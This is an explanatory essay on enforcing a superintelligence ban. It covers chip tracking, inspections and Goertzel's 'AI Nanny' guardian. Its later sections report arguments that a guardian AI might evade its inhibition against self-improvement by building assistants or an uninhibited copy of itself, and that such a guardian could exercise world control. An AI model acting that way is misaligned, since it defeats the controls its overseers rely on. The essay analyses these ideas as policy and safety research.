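# Whether a ban on AI development could be enforced without AI, and how capable its monitors could safely be

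## The problem of policing AI with AI

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, politicians and campaigners want states to ban its development for years or decades. To enforce a ban, somebody would have to notice forbidden projects and stop them before they succeed. People may not be able to do enough of this work without AI, and an AI good enough to do it might also be good enough to produce superintelligence.

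A suppression regime is the laws, inspections, surveillance and force that states would use to uphold a ban on AI development. A monitor is an AI system that the regime uses to detect or stop forbidden AI development.

### Why some people want superintelligence prevented

The main worry is loss of control. An automated process, rather than a programmer, sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a modern AI's behaviour, and nobody knows how to set them by hand to give the AI a chosen goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that AI built this way could become capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that it could cause human extinction, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing other aims. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,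 a nonprofit that has long warned of this outcome. They also cite dangers that do not depend on AI having aims of its own, including war, new biological weapons, mass unemployment and the concentration of power among very few people.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by more than 71,000 people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development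 until a new regulator has set rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### What a suppression regime would have to do

Enforcing a ban means finding the chips, people and research that could lead to superintelligence, judging what they are doing, and intervening where it is forbidden. Chips are the easiest to find because they are physical objects that draw a lot of power. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police trace them through supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Researchers can be interviewed, but only if inspectors know who they are. Ideas for better algorithms are harder to find because they aren't physical and draw no power. Judging is also difficult, because a building full of chips that runs a legal chatbot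 can look much like one that is producing an illegal successor. Under the same proposal, inspectors would have to tell the two apart and check that permitted development used only approved methods. Intervention starts with diplomacy and sanctions but can go much further. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a world in which states sabotage a rival's project before it can succeed.

Each part of enforcement is hard for people for a different reason. Finding violations is hard largely because there is so much to check, while judging them takes understanding, and intervening takes force and sometimes speed. A program can scan a continent's electricity records without understanding machine learning research, but one that decides whether a machine learning paper brings superintelligence closer probably has to understand the paper.

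### Training, inference and weights

During training, a model learns from very large amounts of data to recognise patterns and perform tasks. Training mainly produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is running the trained model on new inputs. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines these terms in much the same way.

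A regime can count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and supervise those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. But algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, lowers the training compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed limit permits more capable models over time.

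Training a leading model occupies a huge number of chips for months. Running one takes far less hardware, and because the weights are a file, anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further for a new purpose. A ban is therefore easiest to enforce before a dangerous model exists. Once somebody has trained one, as Scher and colleagues point out, a regime has to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive measures. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the worst case as an AI that can automate AI research, which people could copy and share and which might need little hardware to run.

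All of this applies to the monitor too, because it is a trained model. Thieves can copy its weights. Its capabilities can also change after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers now commonly improve results by using more computing power at inference. An operator may therefore get a more capable monitor from the same weights by giving it more chips and time.

### The argument in four steps

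The problem of policing AI with AI can be set out as follows.

1. Enforcing a long ban takes more watching, or better judgement, than people can supply.
2. Only AI can supply what is missing.
3. An AI good enough to supply it may also be good enough to build better AI.
4. The enforcer therefore creates the danger that it was meant to prevent.

Parts of this argument date back to at least 2011, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, assumed that people will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and proposed a guardian AI somewhat more intelligent than humans. Turchin (2018), in *Narrow AI Nanny*, agreed that only an AI able to monitor the whole world could prevent superintelligence, but objected that a superintelligent guardian would bring back every control problem it was supposed to remove. He summarized the contradiction as ["AGI must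 exist and non-exist simultaneously"], where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI about as capable as humans across all kinds of cognitive work.

An AI monitor uses the same technology it polices, so improving it may bring it closer to what the ban forbids. Ordinary arms control has no real equivalent of this problem, because the tools inspectors use to find secret nuclear plants, such as radiation detectors, do not become weapons when they are improved.

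The link between steps 1 and 3 is weaker than it looks, because it depends largely on whether a real regime would lack people to watch or people with the judgement to recognise a dangerous idea. If it only needs more watching, a very large number of mediocre AI systems might be enough, and there is no reason to think a mediocre system could design a better AI. If it needs better judgement, the monitor has to understand some AI research, and step 3 becomes much harder to avoid.

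Step 3 also covers two different failures. A monitor might start building better AI on its own, in pursuit of aims its makers never intended. Or an official with access, or a thief with a copy of the weights, might order it to design its successor. Perfect obedience would prevent the first failure but make the monitor more useful to a thief.

Step 3 is also qualified by "may", so the argument shows that a regime with a capable monitor runs a risk, but not how large the risk is. Someone who accepts all four steps could still prefer that risk to having no ban, which is roughly how Goertzel defended his proposal.

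### Floor, danger level and safe window

Two quantities make the argument easier to handle. The floor is the least capability with which a monitor can do its job. The danger level is the capability at which a monitor could itself produce superintelligence, or at which somebody could turn it into one. Write F for the floor, D for the danger level and m for the capability of the monitor. The regime needs

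F ≤ m < D

and some monitor can meet that condition only if F is lower than D. The range between them is the safe window. If F equals or exceeds D, every monitor that is good enough is also dangerous.

A monitor reaches the danger level when it could carry AI development through to superintelligence, alone or in the hands of people who could not otherwise have managed it. Merely contributing to AI development falls below that level. AI tools already write training code, help to design hardware and generate training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

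The nearest published version of this idea is in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019). It suggests that a guardian weaker than superintelligence might follow a "Goldilocks' path", capable enough to control research but not so capable that people couldn't control it. That upper limit differs slightly from the danger level. A monitor that its operators fully control could still be above the danger level, because they might misuse it.

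A regime that relies on monitors would also set a ceiling on their capability, and would try to put it below the danger level, which it can only estimate. Even if a window exists between the floor and the danger level, it may therefore be too narrow to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 50 on some scale, the danger level is 60, and test scores can be off by 15 points either way. A monitor that scores 55 might actually be at 40 and useless, or at 70 and dangerous.

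A law can limit how capable AI monitors may be without mentioning them. The Sanders and Casar summary defines superintelligence to include any system that matches, or could easily be modified to match, human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that definition, a monitor with general human-level ability would itself be illegal.

Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, because real systems are good at some things and poor at others. A monitor could in principle be excellent at spotting hidden data centres but very poor at designing AI. The safe window is wide if a system can be very good at detecting forbidden work while having little ability to do it.

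The main positions on enforcement are claims about F and D:

- The floor is zero. States can enforce the ban with registration, inspections and human investigators, so they need no monitor and the danger level never comes into play. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the chip rules in one such plan to the American rules for medicines like Xanax.
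- The window is open. The regime needs AI, but F is lower than D. Turchin would look for the window among narrow AI systems, which are capable only within a limited kind of task, while Goertzel's proposal puts it slightly above human intelligence.
- The window is closed. The regime needs AI, and F is at least as high as D. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that there is a safe middle of this sort.

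Only one of these can be true of a given ban at any one time. But someone can consistently believe that the floor is zero today and that the window will be closed in ten years, and conclude that a ban has to start soon.

### How the two levels move

Neither quantity is fixed. The floor rises when algorithmic progress lets smaller groups of chips train dangerous models, because there are then more places to watch and each is easier to hide. It also rises as the necessary knowledge spreads. A regime can lower it by reducing the number of chips in the world, or building checks into the chips so that each takes less effort to inspect.

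How capable a monitor can be before it becomes dangerous depends partly on its surroundings. If published research has already solved most of the problems on the way to superintelligence, a fairly modest system could solve the rest. If hardware is plentiful, a system that has designed a successor can also train it. Continued research therefore tends to narrow the window between sufficient and dangerous capability from both sides, while a regime that restricts research and hardware tends to keep it open.

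It probably cannot hold them down completely. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it cannot, because researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or somebody would get around the ban. The length of the ban therefore matters a great deal. A single unchanging monitor could serve throughout only if its capability were at least F's highest value and below D's lowest value. If the regime replaces its monitors as conditions change, the requirement is easier to meet, because F only has to be lower than D at each moment, but the regime has to keep developing new monitors.

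### Two meanings of "bootstrapping"

People use the word "bootstrapping" for two separate problems with a monitor.

One risk is that a monitor could reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or builds a better AI, and the result does the same. In 2011, a commenter called MinibearRex argued that an AI smarter than a human can presumably write an AI smarter than itself. The comment appeared under Althaus's *LINK*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Goertzel's essay. Goertzel had tried to rule this out by giving his guardian a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. Another commenter, jimrandomh, thought such a restriction was a good safeguard for a short period of testing, but a poor basis for giving an AI control of the world.

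The other is the start-up problem, which is that building the monitor may require the development that the regime forbids. For instance, if training an adequate monitor takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit it, and states would have to license someone to exceed the limit. The licensed project would produce knowledge, skilled people and weights, all of which can leak. The same problem would recur whenever states want a better monitor, and again at the end of Goertzel's plan, in which the guardian hands over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. As jimrandomh observed, preparing that successor would take the kind of research and prototyping that the guardian exists to prevent.

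Someone would also have to enforce the ban before the AI monitor is ready. A reader of Goertzel's essay objected that somebody else would be building an AGI while the guardian was still under development. Turchin and colleagues add that creating such a guardian may require a world government, which they think is unlikely to appear peacefully under present conditions. On that view, building the monitor would require something very like the regime that cannot work without it.

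The two problems are independent. Building a monitor might require forbidden research even if the monitor could never improve itself, and an easily built monitor might still improve itself. Timing affects the start-up problem most. A regime that begins after suitable models exist can use them, and the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would keep existing AI in use. But waiting for such models also gives the regime's opponents time to get them.

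## The case that chip controls and human inspectors are enough

The fullest plan for enforcing a ban without AI monitors is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes on each, and an appendix on how to find the world's AI chips. The draft gives every monitoring task to people or fairly simple equipment, though it doesn't explicitly argue that monitoring needs no AI. Scher and colleagues think this would be enough to hold superintelligence back if states acted soon.

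The plan depends on starting before anyone has trained a dangerous model, while enforcement still mostly means controlling thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can find and count these chips without understanding much about AI.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, in which each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

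### Limits on training

Anyone may train a model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers must first submit their code, their data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Larger runs are banned, though the Technical Body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

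The proposal would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it limits compute instead. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and would have been illegal. Between 50 and 100 existing models were over the limit by then. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

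Runs in the middle band may use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors need less skill to check code against a list than to work out whether an unfamiliar technique is dangerous. They still need some, since a developer could try to pass off a new method as an old one. The Technical Body can also ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

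### Finding the chips

The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any linked group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

The number 16 comes from a simple calculation:

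training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

The paper assumes that each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. At that rate, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could carry out a forbidden run, but only very slowly.

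Larger clusters are much faster, so the authorities have to find them sooner. The appendix on locating chips gives a target date for each size, counted from the start of the agreement:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Target for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
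| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The authorities would reach each cluster of 10,000 chips or fewer at about the time it could finish a forbidden run, leaving almost no margin. No state has yet tried to meet these targets, and they conflict with Article V of the draft, which gives states 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 chips.

Finding the largest clusters should be easy. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs as much power as a city. Satellites can detect the buildings, the transmission lines and the waste heat. A government could put a data centre inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, every 10,000 chips would need roughly one tank truck of fuel a day.

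Private researchers already do some of this work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI revised its estimate for a Huawei site called Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*). Intelligence agencies can presumably do at least as well. Epoch finds some sites by chance while studying satellite images of others, according to its *Methodology*, and its database still consists mostly of American data centres.

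None of this helps much with small clusters. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in any city. Scher and colleagues rate electricity monitoring as useless below 10,000 chips and satellites as useless at 100. For small clusters, they rely on compulsory registration, sales records, undercover operations and informants. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. One per cent of the lower figure is 1,000 chips, which could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days if somebody collected them in one place.

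### Controlling the factories

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher guessed that about three factories make nearly all the main processors.

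Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

China is building its own chip supply chain, which means more factories to inspect. This would be a serious problem if China refused to join the ban, but as one of the two leading members it would have to let inspectors in. A country starting from nothing would probably need more than ten years to copy the existing supply chain, according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

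### Checking what the chips are doing

Declared data centres could go on running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish legal inference from forbidden training. One way is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In large training runs, these groups work on different data and constantly exchange updates, which requires very fast links. Chips that only run a finished model exchange far less data. With slow links, a data centre can still serve its users but can't efficiently train a large model.

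Inspectors can also check the owner's log of what the chips did by re-running a random sample of the work on other machines. They then see whether the results match, which requires no understanding of AI. If 1% of the items in the log are false and the inspectors re-run 300, the chance that they miss every false item is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Re-running can't detect work that the owner leaves out of the log, so inspectors would also need to measure power use and network traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that combines network taps with random sampling and re-running.

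Scher said research on these methods was at an early stage, and according to the draft, chips with built-in controls that could withstand a hostile state are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site all the time. The IAEA already supplements its inspections with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors.

If the Technical Body cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. This is probably the best argument that enforcement needs no AI, because a person can always check that a data centre has no power. The regime would lose any useful work the chips were doing, but it would never need a more capable monitor to judge a hard case inside a declared facility.

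### Restricting research

Chip limits alone would eventually fail as algorithms improve, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

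The smaller numbers matter only if the next important idea comes from someone the officials already know. The paper acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI. Scher called verification of the research ban "one of our big question marks", and worried that the United States and China might each hide some chips and set up a secret project with a few of their best scientists.

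The draft relies on informants to expose such projects, and would offer them asylum and protection from retaliation. States could also request challenge inspections, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and, as a last resort, on sabotage or military strikes, which the draft permits where there is credible evidence of a violation.

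### Which tasks the draft gives to AI

The main monitoring tasks in the draft divide as follows:

| Task | What people do | What equipment and ordinary software do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Investigate, inspect, talk to informants | Satellite images, sales records, electricity data |
| Approving training runs | Review code and data, sign approvals | Logs of who has seen the data |
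| Tracking chips | Inspect factories, accompany shipments | Registers of serial numbers |
| Checking chip use | Inspect data centres | Cameras, sensors, slow cables, re-run workloads |
| Enforcing the research ban | Interview researchers, audit organisations | Employment records |
| Testing new models | Choose and run the tests | The tests themselves |

No article gives a monitoring task to an AI. At sensitive sites such as military data centres, "technical/automated" checks could partly replace foreign inspectors, but sensors and ordinary software would fit that description. The notes also mention that many AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons. The notes express uncertainty about how comprehensive that monitoring is and whether it would stay reliable as models improve.

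The draft doesn't prohibit inspectors from using AI, for example to search satellite images, but this would only be a convenience. However, the draft doesn't estimate how many inspectors and analysts the system would need, and a system designed to work without AI could still fail for lack of staff.

### Prescription drugs and Plan A

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip rules would be tolerable to live under because they would resemble the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies also have to prove that their stock is secure. Patients and doctors put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but Xanax remains cheap and nobody thinks the rules have produced a police state.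 He thinks chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

Alexander was defending Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposes in *AI 2040*, a scenario where the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it.

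Plan A is a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, rather than a ban. Companies would keep training more capable models under a gradually rising limit until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans. By then, other AIs would be watching those models and passing anything suspicious to human monitors. So Plan A supports the idea that people can control chips without AI, but it does use AI monitors once there are very capable models to watch. It also has no general ban on research, and would require companies to publish the research behind their models.

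The comparison with medicines is therefore most useful for estimating the burden of chip rules. Alexander expects the rules to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden, and to raise prices by perhaps a few percent. He also accepts, as further drawbacks, a ban on training new models with public weights, and possibly a tax on consumer electronics if production grows enough that people could use them to get around the rules. That is not practical yet, because training one leading model would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

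The comparison with drug regulation is weaker on whether the rules would work. Drug regulation can succeed even if some pills reach the black market every day, but a ban on superintelligence fails the first time somebody gets round it. The comparison also depends on chips remaining hard to make. If people could build dangerous AI at home, enforcement might become more like the war on cocaine, which Alexander himself blames for no-knock raids and drug cartels.

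### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their agreement, including tracking researchers and concentrating chips in monitored sites. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting abuse through joint international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

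This reply is in tension with the rest of their case. The dictatorship they describe requires a superintelligence that does what its makers want, and they think developers are not on track to build one. If they are right, the main reason to accept the agreement's risks is the danger of extinction, and someone who doubts that danger has much less reason to accept those risks.

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that an AI ban would not have to intrude on ordinary people any more than nuclear non-proliferation does, provided that it starts soon. That seems about right for the chip rules. The research ban would be much harder on the people it affects, since officials would question them about their work and follow their careers.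 An American law of 1946 set a precedent by making some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, but the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional.

### "If implemented today"

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but concede that it may rely too heavily on current methods, which need a lot of compute. New methods could change that, and so could models that gain much of their ability from compute used at inference. The website of their institute's book proposes a stricter limit of eight H100s in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, but includes a similar caveat that even if nobody trained another large model, people could study the existing ones and learn how to build AI more efficiently.

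Existing models may be the more urgent problem. The draft lets people keep using them because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is sixteen months old, and models have improved a lot since. In July 2026 Alexander expected models with public weights to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, two of the strongest models at the time, within 6 to 12 months.

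If a model with public weights could do useful AI research, the 16-chip limit would no longer be safe. The limit was chosen because 16 chips are too slow for a large training run, but they can still do a lot of inference. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold roughly a trillion weights at one byte each, so someone could run a very large model on a legal cluster that no inspector visits. Switching off the big data centres would not stop them, and lowering the limit would mean searching for clusters that are harder to find.

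Inspectors inside monitored data centres would have to judge what a model is working on as well as whether anyone is training one. Scher made the same point about the research ban. He thought officials could police it by tracking a fairly small number of experts, "as long as it's mainly humans that you're worried about and not AIs".

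## The case for a slightly superhuman guardian

In 2011 Goertzel proposed a guardian he called an AI Nanny, because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which AI improves so far and so fast that nobody can foresee the result, while people worked out how to go through it safely. Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself and did not much like the idea. He admitted that it was odious, said the same of government, and asked for a realistic alternative that was less odious.

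Goertzel returned to the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs will have given up trying to bring it about. Goertzel offered the guardian as one way this might happen. This version could either delay the Singularity or prevent it forever.

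### The design

The 2011 essay describes a general class of systems rather than a detailed plan. The guardian would have:

- general intelligence "somewhat above the human level"
- connections to surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical
- control of a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings
- an explicit set of goals, and a mechanism that picks the actions it calculates will best achieve them

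Its programmed goals would include:

- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
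- a duty to listen to thoughtful people who think it is misreading its goals

Goertzel suggests that the slightly superhuman guardian might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. Apes cannot follow most of what people do, let alone check it, so an AI with that lead would itself count as a superintelligence under the usual definition. The danger he has in mind is a far more intelligent, "massively superhuman" AI that keeps rewriting itself.

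Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, require less of their guardian. It needs "at least human level intelligence" and should have "no taste for radical self-modification or reproduction". It would give up control once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough, and they set no date for this.

### Why people could not do the monitoring

Goertzel bases his argument on five premises:

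1. Nobody can practically halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, people become less able to monitor it worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. A guardian is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

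Premises 1 and 2 support premise 3, the claim that people cannot do the monitoring. If technology keeps advancing, and each advance lets smaller groups do serious harm, the number of people to watch keeps growing while the abilities of human inspectors stay about the same. The other two premises explain why Goertzel prefers a temporary guardian to a friendly superintelligence or a permanent ban.

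Premise 2 has turned out to be only half true for AI. Algorithmic progress supports it, but training a leading model takes far more hardware than any AI system did in 2011, which makes chip inspections possible. Premise 1 is also weaker than it looks. Goertzel supports it by arguing that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity. That is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but not against a joint agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

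Goertzel and Pitt make the case against human monitoring in more detail. They predict that once a breakthrough makes human-level AI look close, "monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible". They expect a secret AI project to be much harder to discover than a nuclear test, which has physical effects that other countries can detect from a distance. They wrote this before AI training needed buildings that satellites can see.

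Their other reason has held up better. Nobody has a clear rule for telling ordinary narrow AI from a step towards AGI, and a workshop of about a dozen experts had recently tried to devise tests without reaching firm conclusions. An AI guardian would have the same difficulty in deciding which projects to stop. It might do better than an inspector with a rulebook if it could judge each project on its merits, but that would require a deep understanding of AI research.

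### The chimpanzee comparison

One objection Goertzel records is that if somebody creates a technology smarter than the guardian, the guardian might not recognise it in time. He replies that the guardian is significantly smarter than people, and asks the reader to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

This argument has some merit, because the supervisor only has to notice that somebody is trying to build a superintelligence, not understand a finished one. Unlike chimpanzees, though, the people under this guardian would already have built something smarter than themselves, and they might still have the means to do it again. Goertzel and Pitt, who worked on OpenCog, an open-source project to create AGI, acknowledge that one team might use such software to build a guardian while a rival team used its own copy to build a rapidly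 self-improving AI.

The guardian's lead shrinks if the people it supervises have AI of their own, because it must then be measured against people working with the best AI they can get. In 2011 this made little difference, but developers now build AI with the help of AI. If a hidden project has an AI about as capable as the guardian, the guardian is supervising an equal. The minimum intelligence such a guardian needs therefore rises with the AI available to everyone else, but a guardian that obeys its inhibition cannot quickly become smarter in response.

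Goertzel could reply that the guardian would control these tools too, since it is meant to prevent any technology that threatens its goals. The comparison would then probably hold, but only if the guardian takes charge before anyone else has similar AI and then keeps everyone's AI well below its own level for up to 200 years. It would have to restrict many legal uses of AI as well as forbidden research, because a general assistant good enough to help with medicine or engineering could also help its users outwit the guardian.

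### An inhibition against self-improvement

The guardian might well be able to improve itself, but its inhibition would keep it from wanting to. Goertzel accepts that this would prevent it from becoming dramatically more intelligent, which he regards as a temporary drawback.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that such restraints would fail. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasons that an AI with almost any goal has a motive to improve itself, because a better algorithm will help it from then on. If its designers lock it out of its own code, it will treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they give it a "revulsion" to changing itself, it might get around this without touching its original code, either by building other agents to do the improved thinking or by adding a new layer of software and improving only that.

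Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary. He says they apply to AIs that compete with others of roughly equal power, and that the guardian would have no such competitors unless someone got one past its defences. This doesn't really address the point about self-improvement. Omohundro's main example is a chess robot, which would win more games with a better algorithm whether or not it had rivals.

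Goertzel did better in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Muehlhauser argued that a superhuman AI would find a way around hard-wired rules that stopped it from achieving its goals. Goertzel replied that a behaviour can be useful for many goals without many AIs adopting it, especially if people engineer the AIs carefully instead of letting something like natural selection shape them. In the comments, Muehlhauser said he meant rules outside the function that defines the AI's goals. This version of the objection doesn't apply to Goertzel's inhibition, because the inhibition is one of the guardian's goals and an AI that really wants to stay as it is has no reason to look for a way around it.

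But a guardian that only dislikes editing its own code can still build assistants, as Omohundro suggests. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals, point out that it might also build a copy of itself without the inhibition. To close these gaps, the guardian would have to object to any smarter AI existing before the handover, whoever builds it. Goertzel and Pitt partly address this by specifying that it should have no desire to reproduce. Its duty to prevent threatening technologies also helps, but might not cover a smarter assistant that the guardian trusted completely.

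The word "rapidly" leaves another gap. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and even growth of 1% a year, which few people would call rapid, makes something about seven times larger after 200 years. The guardian's other goals also give it reasons to improve, since being smarter would help it end disease and find dangerous projects. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that if it came to want to be rid of its inhibition, the stronger desire would eventually prevail. They think such limits could help control less sophisticated AIs, but that is not how Goertzel wants to use them. The inhibition would conflict with the guardian's other goals from the first day, and whether it would last for decades is a separate question.

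Goertzel and Pitt also suggest a milder restraint for AGIs in general, making them want to consult people and other AIs whenever they modify themselves. This would slow self-improvement without stopping it. A guardian designed this way could stay ahead of the people it polices, but those people would have to approve changes that it understood much better than they did.

### Whether a safe guardian is easier to build than a friendly superintelligence

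Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic objection in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). According to a summary on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, they suggested that making a guardian safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. This is Yudkowsky's term for very advanced AI that acts for the benefit of humanity. If they are right, the guardian would gain very little time, because anyone able to build it safely would nearly be able to build the friendly superintelligence it is meant to allow time for.

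Goertzel's list of goals strongly supports this objection. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, the guardian must predict what billions of people would think about plans they have never heard of. It also needs some idea of which ways of changing their minds are fair, or it could talk them into agreeing. Goertzel calls specifying its goals tough and "without a perfect solution". As a safeguard, he gives the guardian a duty to listen to people who think it has misread its goals, but he concedes that it could misread that duty too. He offers only "Oops" in response to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw shortly after the guardian takes over, when nobody can undo the mistake.

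Goertzel's better argument is that the guardian's goals should be easier to keep fixed, because it hardly rewrites itself. The builders of a self-improving Friendly AI must choose good goals and then make sure those goals survive while the system repeatedly rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent than its makers. By comparison, Goertzel says, building the guardian is "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering problem. Stable goals are a real advantage, but the original goals could still be wrong, and the guardian's inhibition against changing them would then preserve the mistake.

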